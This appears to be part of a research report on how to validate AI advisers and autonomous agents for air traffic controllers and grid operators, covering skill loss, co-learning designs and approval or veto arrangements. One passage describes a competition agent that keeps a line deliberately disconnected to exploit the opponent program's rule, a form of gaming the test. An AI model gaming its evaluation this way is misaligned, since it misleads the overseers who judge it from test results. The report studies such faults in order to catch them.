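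The controllers said they normally try headings, direct routes and speed changes first, and change an aircraft's level only if those won't work. The tool can't propose headings or speed changes. If none of its other instructions is safe, it displays the conflict without a solution and leaves the controller to find a heading. This is likely to happen in crowded airspace, where a controller has the least time to work out an alternative.

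Controllers also keep aircraft further apart than the rules require, typically by an extra 2 to 5 miles in en-route sectors. The extra distance allows for errors in prediction. Suppose these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 miles. Aircraft predicted to cross 7 miles apart would then end up less than the required 5 miles apart about 9% of the time, compared with about once in 2,300 cases for a predicted 10 miles. If the tool proposed a 7-mile crossing, controllers might feel obliged to watch the two aircraft until they had passed, in case they needed to step in, and this would add to their workload. A tester who counts every rejection of the 7-mile advice as under-reliance would be treating the prediction as certain.

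Most of the controllers wanted the tool to assist them but leave them the final decision. Many preferred to choose from several solutions in quiet periods, and some would accept a single solution when busy if they trusted the tool. A test in light traffic could therefore favour a display of several solutions that controllers would find too slow to use in heavy traffic.

### The JARVIS experiment in Toulouse

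JARVIS, another European project, is developing an assistant that learns from controllers' past decisions. ENAC, the French civil aviation university, is working on it with Airbus Defence and Space. They collected training data between May and July 2024, according to ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024). ENAC (2025) reports that they held a dry run in early March 2025 and the first real-time validation session from 24 to 28 March.

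Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes the March experiment. Eight controllers, each with a valid en-route radar licence and over ten years of experience, kept aircraft apart in simulated traffic over three days. They worked in three conditions:

- conflict detection alone
- detection with advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions
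- detection with advice from a method based on expert judgement

Because one condition has no advice, the experiment can show whether advice helps. Comparing the two conditions with advice can show whether an AI that learns from controllers is better than a method that experts designed. When SESAR, the European air traffic research programme that funds JARVIS, announced the experiment, it said it was too early to report outcomes.

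Software played the pilots and the neighbouring sectors. This makes the sessions easier to repeat, but if the simulated neighbours agree to everything at once, advice that needs their agreement will look more practical than it is. The analysis also has to allow for practice, because the three conditions can come in six orders and eight controllers can't be split equally among them. CORDIS gives the assistant's target as technology readiness level 4 on a nine-level scale, which means a technology that works in the laboratory, so a good result would justify a more realistic test but not live use.

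ENAC's *JARVIS* (2025) explains that the assistant imitates human reasoning so that controllers will understand and accept it more easily. But if controllers accept its advice more often than the expert method's, its advice may be better or merely more familiar. To find out which, independent controllers would have to judge both kinds of advice without knowing the source of each.

### Advice that resembles the controller's own style

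In 2022, the MAHALO project tested whether controllers respond better to advice in their own style. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues had 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden solve 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers responded to 18 pieces of advice about two of those conflicts, each between two aircraft. The advice always proposed a new heading and came in three kinds. *Personal* advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions, *group* advice followed those of all participants, and *optimised* advice used neither and was meant to keep the aircraft safely separated with little detour.

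The analysis covers 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Their ratings of how far they agreed with the advice varied by country and conflict:

| Country and conflict | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Higher for optimised than for personal or group |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | Higher for personal and optimised than for group |
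| Sweden, conflict B | Higher for personal and group than for optimised |

Controllers did not always prefer the personal advice, which was based on their own style, partly because most of them had no fixed style. When they faced the same conflict six times, they varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart they kept the two. The researchers also had too little data to train a separate AI model for each person, so they built the personal advice from whatever patterns they could find. In Italian conflict A, when the advice came without an explanation, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice.

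The optimised advice also differed between the countries, because the researchers had given the program different options. For conflict A, the target separation between the aircraft was 6.6 miles in Italy and 10.7 in Sweden. The advice was therefore optimal only under particular settings, and Swedish controllers who reduced the distance weren't necessarily making the solution worse.

Westin and colleagues found that distance partly explained the responses. Controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimised advice's target generally responded to it more favourably. This is plausible, but the number of possible comparisons weakens the evidence. Seven measures, two countries, two conflicts and three levels of explanation allowed 84 comparisons. Eleven were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and one of the eleven went in the opposite direction.

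The available buttons also affected the results. Controllers in Italy could change the heading or choose a new level for the same aircraft, but they couldn't reject the advice and move the other aircraft instead. Only the Swedish version had a reject button. Controllers in Italy may therefore have "accepted" an instruction when they wanted a solution the interface didn't allow.

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers and concludes that personalisation is important for controllers' acceptance of advice. In one earlier experiment, controllers accepted 77.8% of advice in their own style and 66.7% of advice in another controller's style, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, controllers liked advice in their own style best, closely followed by a compromise between their style and the shortest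 travel time. They were less likely to accept advice that only minimised travel time.

### Is familiar advice better advice?

Familiar advice has advantages. A controller can probably check it faster, and Swedish controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice in conflict A. A habit such as keeping aircraft well apart may also reflect risks that an optimising program does not account for.

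But an adviser that copies a controller also copies that controller's mistakes. Suppose a controller tends to turn aircraft to the right and sometimes overlooks traffic approaching from that side. An AI trained on this controller's decisions may recommend the same turn, and the controller will accept it for the same reason they would have chosen it themselves. Acceptance would be high, but the advice would have little value as a second opinion. The survey warns that designing for high acceptance could lead to over-trust, which it says developers of air traffic control tools have hardly considered.

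MAHALO can't settle the question, because none of its three kinds of advice was deliberately wrong. A better test would vary style and correctness independently. In the AWARE example, testers could hide aircraft C from the adviser but leave it on the controller's radar. "Level B off at 38,000 feet" would then be a plausible mistake that an attentive controller could catch. Some controllers would receive it in their usual style and others in an unfamiliar one. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

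| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 90% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar style | 70% | 20% |

If one piece of advice in five is wrong, controllers accept 82% of advice in the familiar style and 60% in the unfamiliar style. These rates combine right and wrong advice. Per 100 pieces of advice in the familiar style, controllers reject only eight right ones instead of 24, but they accept ten wrong ones instead of four. Whether the familiar style is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser errs in service and how much harm each accepted error does.

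### Three ways to explain a solution

The ARTIMATION project tested explanations on 21 people at ENAC. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, describe 11 experts, mostly instructors, with an average age of 41, and ten students at the end of their training, with an average age of 22. (The paper's abstract gives these two numbers the wrong way round.)

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best, generated a solution to each conflict. Participants saw the solution in one of three forms. The "black box" display showed only the instructions and new flight paths. The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come too close to another. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the latest version that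 would still work.

Participants first watched 45 seconds of traffic. They then studied the solution for between 30 and 60 seconds, drew the solution they would choose themselves and answered questions. In the discussions afterwards, they named the display they preferred:

| Preferred display | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 11 | 6 |
| Heat map | 0 | 3 |
| Storyboard | 0 | 1 |

The experts said the black box was simpler and let them decide faster. Participants also warned that the heat map could cover important information on the radar screen. Students who liked the heat map found it visually appealing and valued being able to look for their own solution.

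Students reported trusting and understanding the advice more than experts did. This is probably because the experts saw more to question, not because the students understood the solutions better than their instructors. Testers could measure understanding with a question that has a right answer, such as which aircraft would come too close if the pilot turned a minute late.

Experts also tended to compare the advice with their own solution, which they assumed was better, whereas students gave both equal weight. When the two solutions differed, students more often began to doubt their own, which helps when the AI is right but is dangerous when it is wrong. This difference between the groups is another reason not to apply students' acceptance rates to experienced controllers.

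### Less effort with a heat map

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, analysed brain signals from the same 21 people. They estimated workload by dividing the strength of slow theta waves at the front of the head by that of alpha waves further back. A higher ratio indicates more mental effort.

The ratio was lower with the heat map than with the black box (p = 0.034), by a similar amount for experts and students. However, the choice of display accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the ratio, while differences between individuals accounted for about 90%. The heat map may have made the solution easier to understand, or it may have reassured participants so that they checked less, and brain signals can't show which.

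Cartocci and colleagues suggest that displays like this could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure speed, accuracy or errors. Testers could get some of this evidence from the participants' drawings by running each one in a simulator and counting how many left a conflict unresolved or created a new one.

The two papers also contradict each other. Both combine the same two questions, which asked whether participants liked the interface and whether they would want to use the tool in future. Hurter and colleagues report significantly higher scores for the black box than for the heat map (p = 0.033), while Cartocci and colleagues report significantly higher scores for the heat map (p = 0.048). The experts' unanimous preference fits Hurter and colleagues' result better. The project's data are online, so other researchers could check the results, but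 until they do, neither is good evidence of what controllers would want to use.

### Do explanations improve performance?

MAHALO also varied the amount of explanation. Controllers saw a line showing the new heading, the line plus a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the line and diagram plus a short text. More explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, though responses tended to become slightly less favourable. In Italian conflict B, more explanation raised agreement with group advice but lowered it for personal and optimised advice.

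Westin and colleagues argue that lower acceptance doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation has failed. If an explanation shows that the AI is aiming for 7 miles, a controller who wants 10 has a reason to reject the advice. A good explanation should increase acceptance of right advice and reduce acceptance of wrong advice, so total acceptance may not change. Suppose an AI gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, controllers accept 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 76 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Total acceptance is 80 in both cases, but over-reliance, the share of wrong advice accepted, falls from 80% to 20%.

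Neither MAHALO nor ARTIMATION deliberately gave controllers wrong advice or measured how many errors they caught, so this work leaves largely untested whether explanations improve performance. The results are evidence against the simpler claim that controllers will welcome more explanation. In the ARTIMATION discussions, participants said detailed explanations would suit training and planning better than live traffic, where reading them could draw attention away from other aircraft.

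In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about whether they would want explanations from an imaginary AI that proposes turning one aircraft and changing the level of another. If the advice matched their own judgement, all eight would accept it and seven would need no explanation. If they disagreed with it, about half would want one. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports afterwards, and six wanted them for learning from the AI.

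These answers support a display that is brief by default and explains more on request. One controller suggested a "Why?" button. But the interviews were about an imaginary tool, so they can't show who would press the button during a busy hour. In a test, the log should record each time a controller opens an explanation and whether they change their mind afterwards.

The controller and the AI can also agree and both be wrong. They may rely on the same wrong wind forecast, or both may overlook aircraft C. The controller then sees no reason to ask for an explanation. Explaining everything would be a poor remedy, because an explanation based on the same wrong forecast would sound just as convincing. A separate automatic check against all nearby traffic could catch the mistake about aircraft C without taking the controller any time to read, but it would not catch a wrong forecast that it also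 uses.

### Advice for supervisors who split and merge sectors

A supervisor often has an hour or more to decide whether to split a sector, so explanations may be more useful for this decision than for resolving conflicts. In AI4REALNET's use case for this task, the AI would forecast the traffic in each sector and recommend when to open or close one, and the supervisor would decide.

A supervisor's acceptance of the AI's advice would be an especially misleading measure of success because the effects of the advice come later. Suppose a military exercise will close part of the airspace at 14:00. At 12:45, the AI recommends merging two sectors at 13:30, but its forecast omits 12 flights that will divert around the exercise. The supervisor agrees. If the testers end the session at 13:00, they will record a quick decision and a satisfied supervisor, but they will miss one controller struggling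 with too many aircraft by 14:30.

The test therefore needs to continue until the consequences are clear, ideally with controllers working in the affected sectors. Useful measures would be how many minutes a sector has more traffic than its controllers can handle and how many controller hours the plan uses. Both are necessary because a supervisor could avoid overloads by keeping every sector open all day, which would waste staff. The controllers should also rate their own workload, since the supervisor may be pleased with a plan that is hard on them.

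Testers should compare the AI with a single screen that shows the same traffic forecast but no recommendations, so they can separate the benefit of the AI from the benefit of having everything on one screen. They can then plant errors that a supervisor could reasonably catch, such as a plan that relies on a controller who has gone home ill.

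## Testing co-learning over repeated sessions

The MAHALO researchers fitted their advice to each controller only once and did not adjust it to how the controllers responded. In co-learning, the operator and the AI both keep changing, so testers have to follow the same operators for weeks to find out whether the changes last.

### How the AI learns from the operator

An AI can learn from an operator's corrections, choices and demonstrations. It learns more when the operator modifies a recommendation than when the operator rejects one, because the modification includes a better answer.

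An operator's choices show how they weigh one aim against another. Suppose the AI scores plans as in the GridOptions example, by highest line load plus *k* points per switching (lower is better), but has to learn *k* from the operator. One day the operator chooses a plan with a load of 98% and no switching over one with 85% and three switchings, so 98 < 85 + 3*k* and *k* is above 4.3. The next day the operator prefers 80% with three switchings to 98% with none, so 80 + 3*k* < 98 and *k* is below 6. Together, the two choices put *k* between 4.3 and 6.

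The calculation assumes that the operator was weighing load against switching. If they avoided switching on the first day because a crew was working in the substation that afternoon, the AI has wrongly learned that the operator dislikes switching in general.

Demonstrations are recordings of operators at work. An AI can search for the goals that would explain the recorded actions, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But different goals often explain the same actions. For example, an operator who never cuts wind power may consider doing so a bad remedy or may never have needed to.

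Testers should check whether the AI has learned from a correction and what it has learned. If an operator mentions once that a crew is at a substation, the AI should still avoid that substation an hour later, and should stop avoiding it when the crew leaves. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the "correction burden" alongside performance. A simple measure is how many times an operator has to make the same correction.

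### How the operator learns from the AI

Mussi and colleagues list four things for operators to learn about: the network, the AI's abilities and limits, the effect of their decisions on colleagues, and their own habits. Recommendations alone may teach them little of this. *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* (Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI that only supplies solutions to a teacher who tells students the answer to a hard mathematics problem. At best the students learn something by accident, and at worst they lose skill.

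They propose four other kinds of support. Suppose an operator expects line A to reach 90% of its limit by 14:00. The AI could show which other lines affect line A (*transparency*) or let the operator try out remedies in a simulation (*exploration*). It could ask which measurements led the operator to expect 90% (*animation*). Afterwards, it could show that the operator's forecasts for windy afternoons are usually too low (*mirroring*). Operators learn most from this if they go through a full cycle of experiencing a situation, reflecting on it, forming a rule and trying the rule out.

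These proposals come from theories of learning, and AI4REALNET has not yet evaluated them with operators. They also take operators' time. A question that helps an operator think on a quiet evening could be a nuisance during a storm, so testers should record when the AI asks each question and what the operator is doing at the time.

### Adaptation, training and co-learning

Ordinary training changes only the operator, whereas an AI can adapt to an operator who learns nothing from it. In the air traffic project CODA, for example, automation responds to predictions of the controller's mental state. IPTC-UPM, a research centre at the Technical University of Madrid, reports that workload, stress and fatigue improved in CODA's tests. These improvements aren't evidence that controllers became more skilled.

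Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021), in *Becoming Team Members*, use "co-adaptation" for mutual changes that develop within seconds to hours and may not last. They reserve "co-learning" for changes that develop over hours to weeks, persist, and come from a deliberate effort to improve. But Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, found that studies sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, so readers have to check who changed and for how long.

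### A test with three groups

The following design can tell these cases apart. Testers assign operators to the groups by lot.

| Stage | Learning-AI group | Frozen-AI group | No-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first session | Today's tools | Today's tools | Today's tools |
| Six weekly sessions | An AI that learns from each operator | The same AI, but it never changes | Today's tools |
| New scenarios | The AI as it is after six sessions | The unchanged AI | Today's tools |
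| More new scenarios, AI removed | Today's tools | Today's tools | Today's tools |
| Three months later | Today's tools | Today's tools | Today's tools |

The no-AI group shows how much operators improve through practice alone. The frozen-AI group also gets used to working with an AI, so any further gain in the learning-AI group should come from the AI's learning. The testers need new scenarios because the operator and the AI may both have memorised the old ones. They remove the AI to find out what the operators can do alone, and the session three months later shows whether that changes with time.

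Swapping AI versions at the end can show where a gain came from. Operators from the learning-AI group spend a session with the AI's original version, while operators from the frozen-AI group work with a version that learned from someone else. If the learning-AI group does just as well with the original version, the operators have improved. If the frozen-AI group also does better with the learned version, the AI has improved for everyone. If the gain appears only when operators work with the AI that learned from them, it depends on the match between the two and may disappear when the shift changes.

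The test must use situations that operators rarely meet at work, such as overloads after the loss of two lines. Six sessions with an AI won't erode their skill at relieving ordinary overloads, because they do that every day with today's tools. With eight operators per group, the design takes 240 operator sessions before any swaps, more than most control rooms could spare. Developers could run the test first with trainees on a part-task simulation, then repeat the most important comparisons with a few licensed operators.

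### When the pair improves and the operator gets worse

These invented results show the average share of overloads that each group relieves in time:

| Stage | Learning AI | Frozen AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first session, alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| First weekly session | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| Sixth weekly session | 94% | 88% | 85% |
| New scenarios | 91% | 87% | 84% |
| More new scenarios, AI removed | 72% | 78% | 84% |
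| Three months later, alone | 71% | 77% | 83% |

Taken alone, the weekly sessions suggest that co-learning worked. Operators with the learning AI improved by ten points, compared with four for those with the frozen AI and five for those with today's tools. On new scenarios, operators with the learning AI were still four points ahead of those with the frozen one, so most of the advantage didn't come from memorisation.

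Without the AI, however, the same operators fell from 80% to 72%, while the no-AI group rose to 84%. They were 12 points worse than they might have been with ordinary practice. The frozen-AI group was six points behind the no-AI group, so about half of the gap came from working with an AI at all and the other half from working with one that learned. The gap hadn't closed three months later.

Individual operators could still differ widely from the average. Suppose the eight operators' changes were −15, −14, −12, −10, −6, −5, −2 and 0 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −12.7 to −3.3. If the test plan allowed a loss of up to 3 points, the result would be a clear failure.

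A control room needs a minimum standard for unaided performance, however well operators perform with the AI, because the AI may be unavailable when overloads are most dangerous. For example, a storm that disconnects two lines can also cut the AI's data link. If the AI were unavailable in one overload out of ten, operators would act too late in 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 28%, or about 11% of cases, which is still better than the no-AI group's 16%. But this calculation assumes that the AI fails at random moments, which is unlikely.

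Before blaming lost skill, testers should check that the operators had a refresher on the old screens. Testers may also be able to tell from the logs whether operators chose worse remedies or stopped searching sooner. During the weekly sessions, testers can record who first proposed each successful remedy. If the operator's share of these proposals falls from half to a tenth while the joint score rises, the AI is probably doing more of the thinking.

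The joint score alone can mislead, as *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports. In a cooking game, the AI could do most of the work by itself, so the score hid any improvement in the human players. Over time, people also delivered more of the dishes and left other jobs to the AI, but the joint score did not visibly change.

### Evidence of lost skill from other fields

Several recent experiments have given people AI help and then removed it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI and then more problems alone. Those with the AI did better at first. After losing it, they solved 57% of the problems, fewer than the control group, and gave up on more. Some people in the AI group may have passed the initial screening only because the AI gave them the answers, which the researchers addressed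 in a second experiment. Testers in a control room can avoid this problem by measuring every operator's unaided skill first.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once the AI was removed. But people who struggle with puzzles are probably more likely to ask for help, which is a reason to assign operators to groups randomly instead of comparing heavy and light users of the same AI.

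The loss isn't inevitable. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which unrestricted AI help harmed high-school students' later unaided work in mathematics, while a tutor that guided them largely avoided the harm. It also describes another experiment that detected neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning.

The best-known evidence from experienced professionals is about colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, the share of unaided examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists serious objections to blaming the AI: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. None of this research involved control room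 operators, and much of it lasted for a single session, so it isn't a basis for predicting how large a loss to expect, but it does justify the expense of the AI-removed session.

### Shared habits and the next shift

Some faults appear only because the AI learns from the operator. An AI that learns to copy an operator's style can also pick up the operator's mistakes. Suppose the operator and the AI each miss 10% of problems on lines next to an overloaded one. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same problem only 1% of the time. If the AI learns to copy the operator, both can miss the same problem up to 10% of the time.

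To detect whether the AI has copied an operator's habits, independent experts can judge its recommendations on a fixed set of cases before and after it has learned. If the recommendations agree more with the operator and less with the experts afterward, that would indicate a copied habit. The set should include cases that each operator handled badly in the first session.

An operator and an AI can also settle into a routine that works until something unusual happens. For example, the AI may report a neighbouring line only when it is close to its limit, and the operator gradually takes silence to mean that the line is safe. If the AI's data link then fails, the AI will be silent whether or not the line is safe. Weekly sessions of ordinary overloads would strengthen this routine without testing it, so some sessions need to include a rare fault.

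Routines can also fail with a new partner. *NestRL* (2026) trained pairs of AI agents together in a cooking game and then swapped their partners. Agents that succeeded with their original partners often failed with others, even when both had learned the same recipe. People are more flexible than these agents, but operators work in shifts, so the AI gets a new partner at every handover. One operator may have taught the AI to switch lines early, while the next may prefer to cut wind power and not know why the list of remedies looks different.

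Giving each operator a personal version of the AI avoids some of these problems, but the AI's top-ranked remedy may then change if the shift changes during an overload. Testers should stage such a handover and check whether the incoming operator understands both the situation and the new ranking. It may be safer to personalise only the display and let the AI learn about the grid from corrections that several operators have approved.

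Developers can also train an AI to adapt to unfamiliar partners. In a study with 25 people, the NestRL agent delivered dishes in 79.6% of episodes, more than the strongest competing agent, and participants rated it more adaptive. Each person played ten short episodes with each agent, so the result concerns quick adaptation, not habits that develop over months.

### Versions and new validation

Developers can collect corrections, build a new version once a month and release it only after testing, so that test results don't go out of date with every correction. Each version needs a number and a record of the corrections used to build it, and the control room must be able to restore the previous version.

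The extent of testing should depend on what the learning changed:

| Change | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Wording or level of detail, with the same remedies in the same order | Replay saved cases and have a few operators check the display |
| Which remedy comes first, among types that operators have already tested | Replay saved cases, have experts judge every difference, and run a short operator test with planted errors |
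| A new type of remedy, a new part of the grid, a new kind of error or more authority to act | A new validation with operators |

Changing the order of the remedies matters because busy operators may usually take the one at the top. Suppose a new version changes the top remedy in 40 of 1,000 saved cases, and experts judge 30 of the changes better, six equally good and four worse. The new version is better overall, but the developers shouldn't release it if all four worse choices occur during storms. As with safety margins, they should also compare each version with the last one that passed a full validation, not only with the previous month's.

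Even if the AI stays the same for a year, the operators who passed the validation with it may check its output less or know less than they did then. A control room could repeat the AI-removed session every year and, if performance falls below the agreed minimum, require a new validation or more practice without the AI.

The law may not require these repeated tests. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system can keep learning without a new conformity assessment if the provider specified and documented the changes at the initial assessment. Control rooms therefore need their own rule for when to bring operators back into the simulator.

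### The search-and-rescue experiments

The closest controlled experiments come from Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Van Zoelen and colleagues had 24 people work with a simulated robot to free an earthquake victim from under rocks. The robot could lift and break large rocks, while the person could better predict which rocks would fall. Each pair played one level five times and a harder one three times. The robot learned which of three ready-made strategies to use, based on the time taken and the harm to the victim.

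The researchers grouped 21 participants by behaviour. Eight didn't adapt to the robot, six learned to alternate between acting and waiting, and seven guided it, for example by standing on a rock they wanted it to break. With these seven, the robot learned to pick up or break large rocks on request before the harder level began. This suggests that the participants' learning influenced the robot's, but van Zoelen and colleagues did not test the difference between groups statistically. They acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of the task, the person and the robot, and suggest adding a simulated human partner as a baseline. By their definition, a single session of eight runs shows co-adaptation but not yet co-learning.

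van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether prompts help people to learn. Their 45 participants searched for victims with a robot that followed programmed rules. One group learned only from experience. The other also received explanations, assignments and questions, such as why the robot was standing still in a doorway. (It was sheltering from an earthquake that it had predicted.)

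The prompts clearly improved knowledge. Afterwards, 18 of 23 participants with prompts knew how to tell that an earthquake was coming, compared with 8 of 22 without them, and 20 knew where to shelter, compared with 9. Earthquakes also hit participants with prompts less often, about 8.5 times instead of 11. But no other measure of team performance differed significantly, and participants with prompts reported a higher mental load. The researchers suggest that the training may have been too short for the extra knowledge to improve performance.

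This experiment compared two ways of helping people learn. It had no group with a robot that never changed, no session without the robot and no later retest. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe it as a first step and plan to study the AI's learning later. This experiment's participants came from a volunteer database and the Netherlands Defence Academy, while those in the 2021 experiment were mostly young graduates with little experience of working with robots.

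The wider literature also lacks good evidence on whether grid operators, train dispatchers or air traffic controllers improve through co-learning, or on what happens to their skills. Kumar and colleagues collected 77 reports published before 2024, mostly about robots, games and brain-computer interfaces. The tasks include waiting tables in a virtual restaurant, carrying a table with a robot and, somewhat closer to infrastructure, air cargo logistics.

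### Designs for grids and airspace

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, describe how TenneT's operators could work more closely with a successor to GridOptions. In two sessions in the control room, operators thought aloud while the researchers studied their decisions. The operators worked differently depending on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecasts were, so the researchers designed three collaboration patterns:

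| Pattern | When | What the operator does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted outage remediation | In real time | Limits the search to one region and to remedies that take under five minutes | Quickly finds remedies that fit |
| Staggered planning | Within the day | Fixes the arrangement of one substation, then asks for the best addition | Improves the plan step by step and gives a warning if new forecasts undermine it |
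| Scenario-driven exploration | The day before | Picks two conflicting forecasts and looks for a plan that works for both | Finds plans for each forecast and tests them against the other |

These patterns are designs, and the researchers have not reported testing them. They would allow a real exchange, since the operator could change the AI's search instead of only choosing from its results. But they cover single planning tasks and include no step in which the AI learns from the operator's choices for the next day. Developers would have to add such a step before anyone could test the patterns as co-learning. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would wait until the current GridOptions has proved reliable, robust and explainable before trying more advanced ways for the operator and AI to work together.

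AI4REALNET is also developing ways for an AI to learn from people. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, its methods include inverse reinforcement learning, an agent that takes preferences into account, and interactive evolution of airspace sectors. In interactive evolution, a program typically proposes several ways to divide the airspace, a supervisor picks the better ones, and the program generates similar ones. After a few rounds, the proposals should suit the supervisor. A test would need to measure whether they also suit the controllers who work in those sectors, and whether the supervisor has learned anything that helps when working without the program.

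CORDIS reports progress on these methods up to September 2025 but gives no results from co-learning with operators. AI4REALNET does not appear to have published any such results from its two validation campaigns yet. The project is due to end in March 2027, which leaves little time for a retest months after the last session.

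## Testing directive autonomy and the return to human control

In co-learning, operators make decisions every day, but under directive autonomy an operator may go a whole shift without making one and then have two minutes to take over a network that the AI has been running for hours. A test therefore has to include the quiet hours as well as the emergency.

### The operator as director

A director sets goals and limits, watches for exceptions rather than monitoring everything, changes the instructions when the situation changes, and takes over when the AI can't continue. On a grid, an exception might be a line close to its limit, an AI action that doesn't fit the instructions, or a measurement that has stopped changing.

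Testers can easily forget to test whether directors update their instructions, because nothing visibly fails when an instruction is out of date. In the earlier grid example, the operator told the AI not to touch a substation where a crew was working. If the crew leaves at 13:00 and the operator forgets to lift the ban, the AI may cut wind power all afternoon when a simple switching action would have been enough. Testers can stage such a change and record how long the outdated instruction stays in force.

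The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* expects automation to handle flights within a predefined scope, but acknowledges that some situations will be too complex for it. A controller who takes over in one of these situations has to solve a difficult problem with little preparation.

### Approval, veto and review

de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, distinguish two ways of asking for consent. Under "managed by consent", the automation acts only after the controller accepts its proposal. Under "managed by exception", it acts unless the controller rejects the proposal within a set time. An AI can also act immediately and leave the operator to review the action later.

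| Arrangement | If the operator doesn't respond | What testers should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action after approval | Nothing happens | Right actions that come too late, and wrong proposals that the operator approves |
| Action unless vetoed | The AI acts when the time runs out | Wrong actions that go ahead, and whether the operator had looked at them |
| Action reviewed afterwards | The action stands | How long the operator takes to find a wrong action, and whether they can still reverse it |

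Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them wrong. The operator responds in time to 90% of both the right and the wrong proposals. When responding, the operator accepts every right action and catches 80% of the wrong ones. If the AI needs approval, about two wrong actions go ahead (10 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.8), but 99 right ones don't happen in time. If it acts unless vetoed, every right action happens and about three wrong ones go ahead (10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.8). Requiring approval therefore prevents one wrong action and 99 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong action does far more harm than a missing one.

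The calculation assumes that operators check equally carefully under both arrangements. An operator who has approved 300 correct proposals may approve the next one without reading it, so testers should log how long operators spend on each proposal and what they open before answering.

Reviewing actions afterwards works only when the operator can reverse them before they do harm. A grid operator can restore a wind farm's output after an unnecessary cut. But an aircraft at cruising speed covers seven or eight nautical miles a minute, so a controller who reviews a bad turn one minute later may be too late.

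### The agent alone

Testers should start by testing the AI agent alone, then check whether it carries out instructions as the operator intended, whether operators notice faults after a long quiet period, and finally whether operators can take over from the agent. The later tests need more of the operators' time, so it makes sense to find the agent's own faults first.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test from a grid competition linked to AI4REALNET. The agent uses optimisation and short simulations instead of a learned rule. On a simulated grid with 118 connection points, it completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios. In the other 19 (9%), the simulation ended early, for example because the grid had collapsed.

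Part of the agent's strategy would make no sense on a real grid. The competition's opponent program disconnects lines without warning, but it cancels an attack if any of the lines it could target in that region is already out of service. The agent therefore deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each region. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose this tactic and state that its effect depends on the rule. A storm can damage lines even when others nearby are already disconnected, and an operator who found a healthy line switched off would probably reconnect it. Before operators see an agent, testers should look for tactics like this and repeat the scenarios without the rule that rewards them.

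The agent-only test should also record how much the agent changes the grid. The competition allowed one substation change and one line operation per region in every five-minute step. On a grid with three regions, that limit would allow up to 72 switching actions an hour, and an operator who took over would have to work out which of them still mattered.

### Two agents take the trainee controllers' exam

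Carvell and colleagues gave agents working alone a more demanding test, judged by humans. They adapted the basic course that NATS gives to new air traffic controllers, which follows requirements set by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. In fifteen workshops with controllers and instructors, they decided which of the course's objectives an AI agent should meet.

The course covers six areas of competence, and the agents' exam covered four of them:

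- *Safety*: keeping aircraft separated, and making sure that they will stay that way
- *Controlling*: giving accurate and timely instructions that suit each aircraft's performance
- *Planning*: foreseeing conflicts and preparing for them
- *Coordination*: delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level

The exam left out communication, because the agents sent instructions through software instead of by radio. It also left out human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

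Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises in the digital twin of UK airspace while an instructor watched. The instructor graded every competence on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote down the reasons. A certified assessor then read all the reports and rated each competence satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There was no fixed pass mark. The assessor could forgive a small, isolated error but not a pattern of errors. An agent had to be satisfactory in all four areas to pass.

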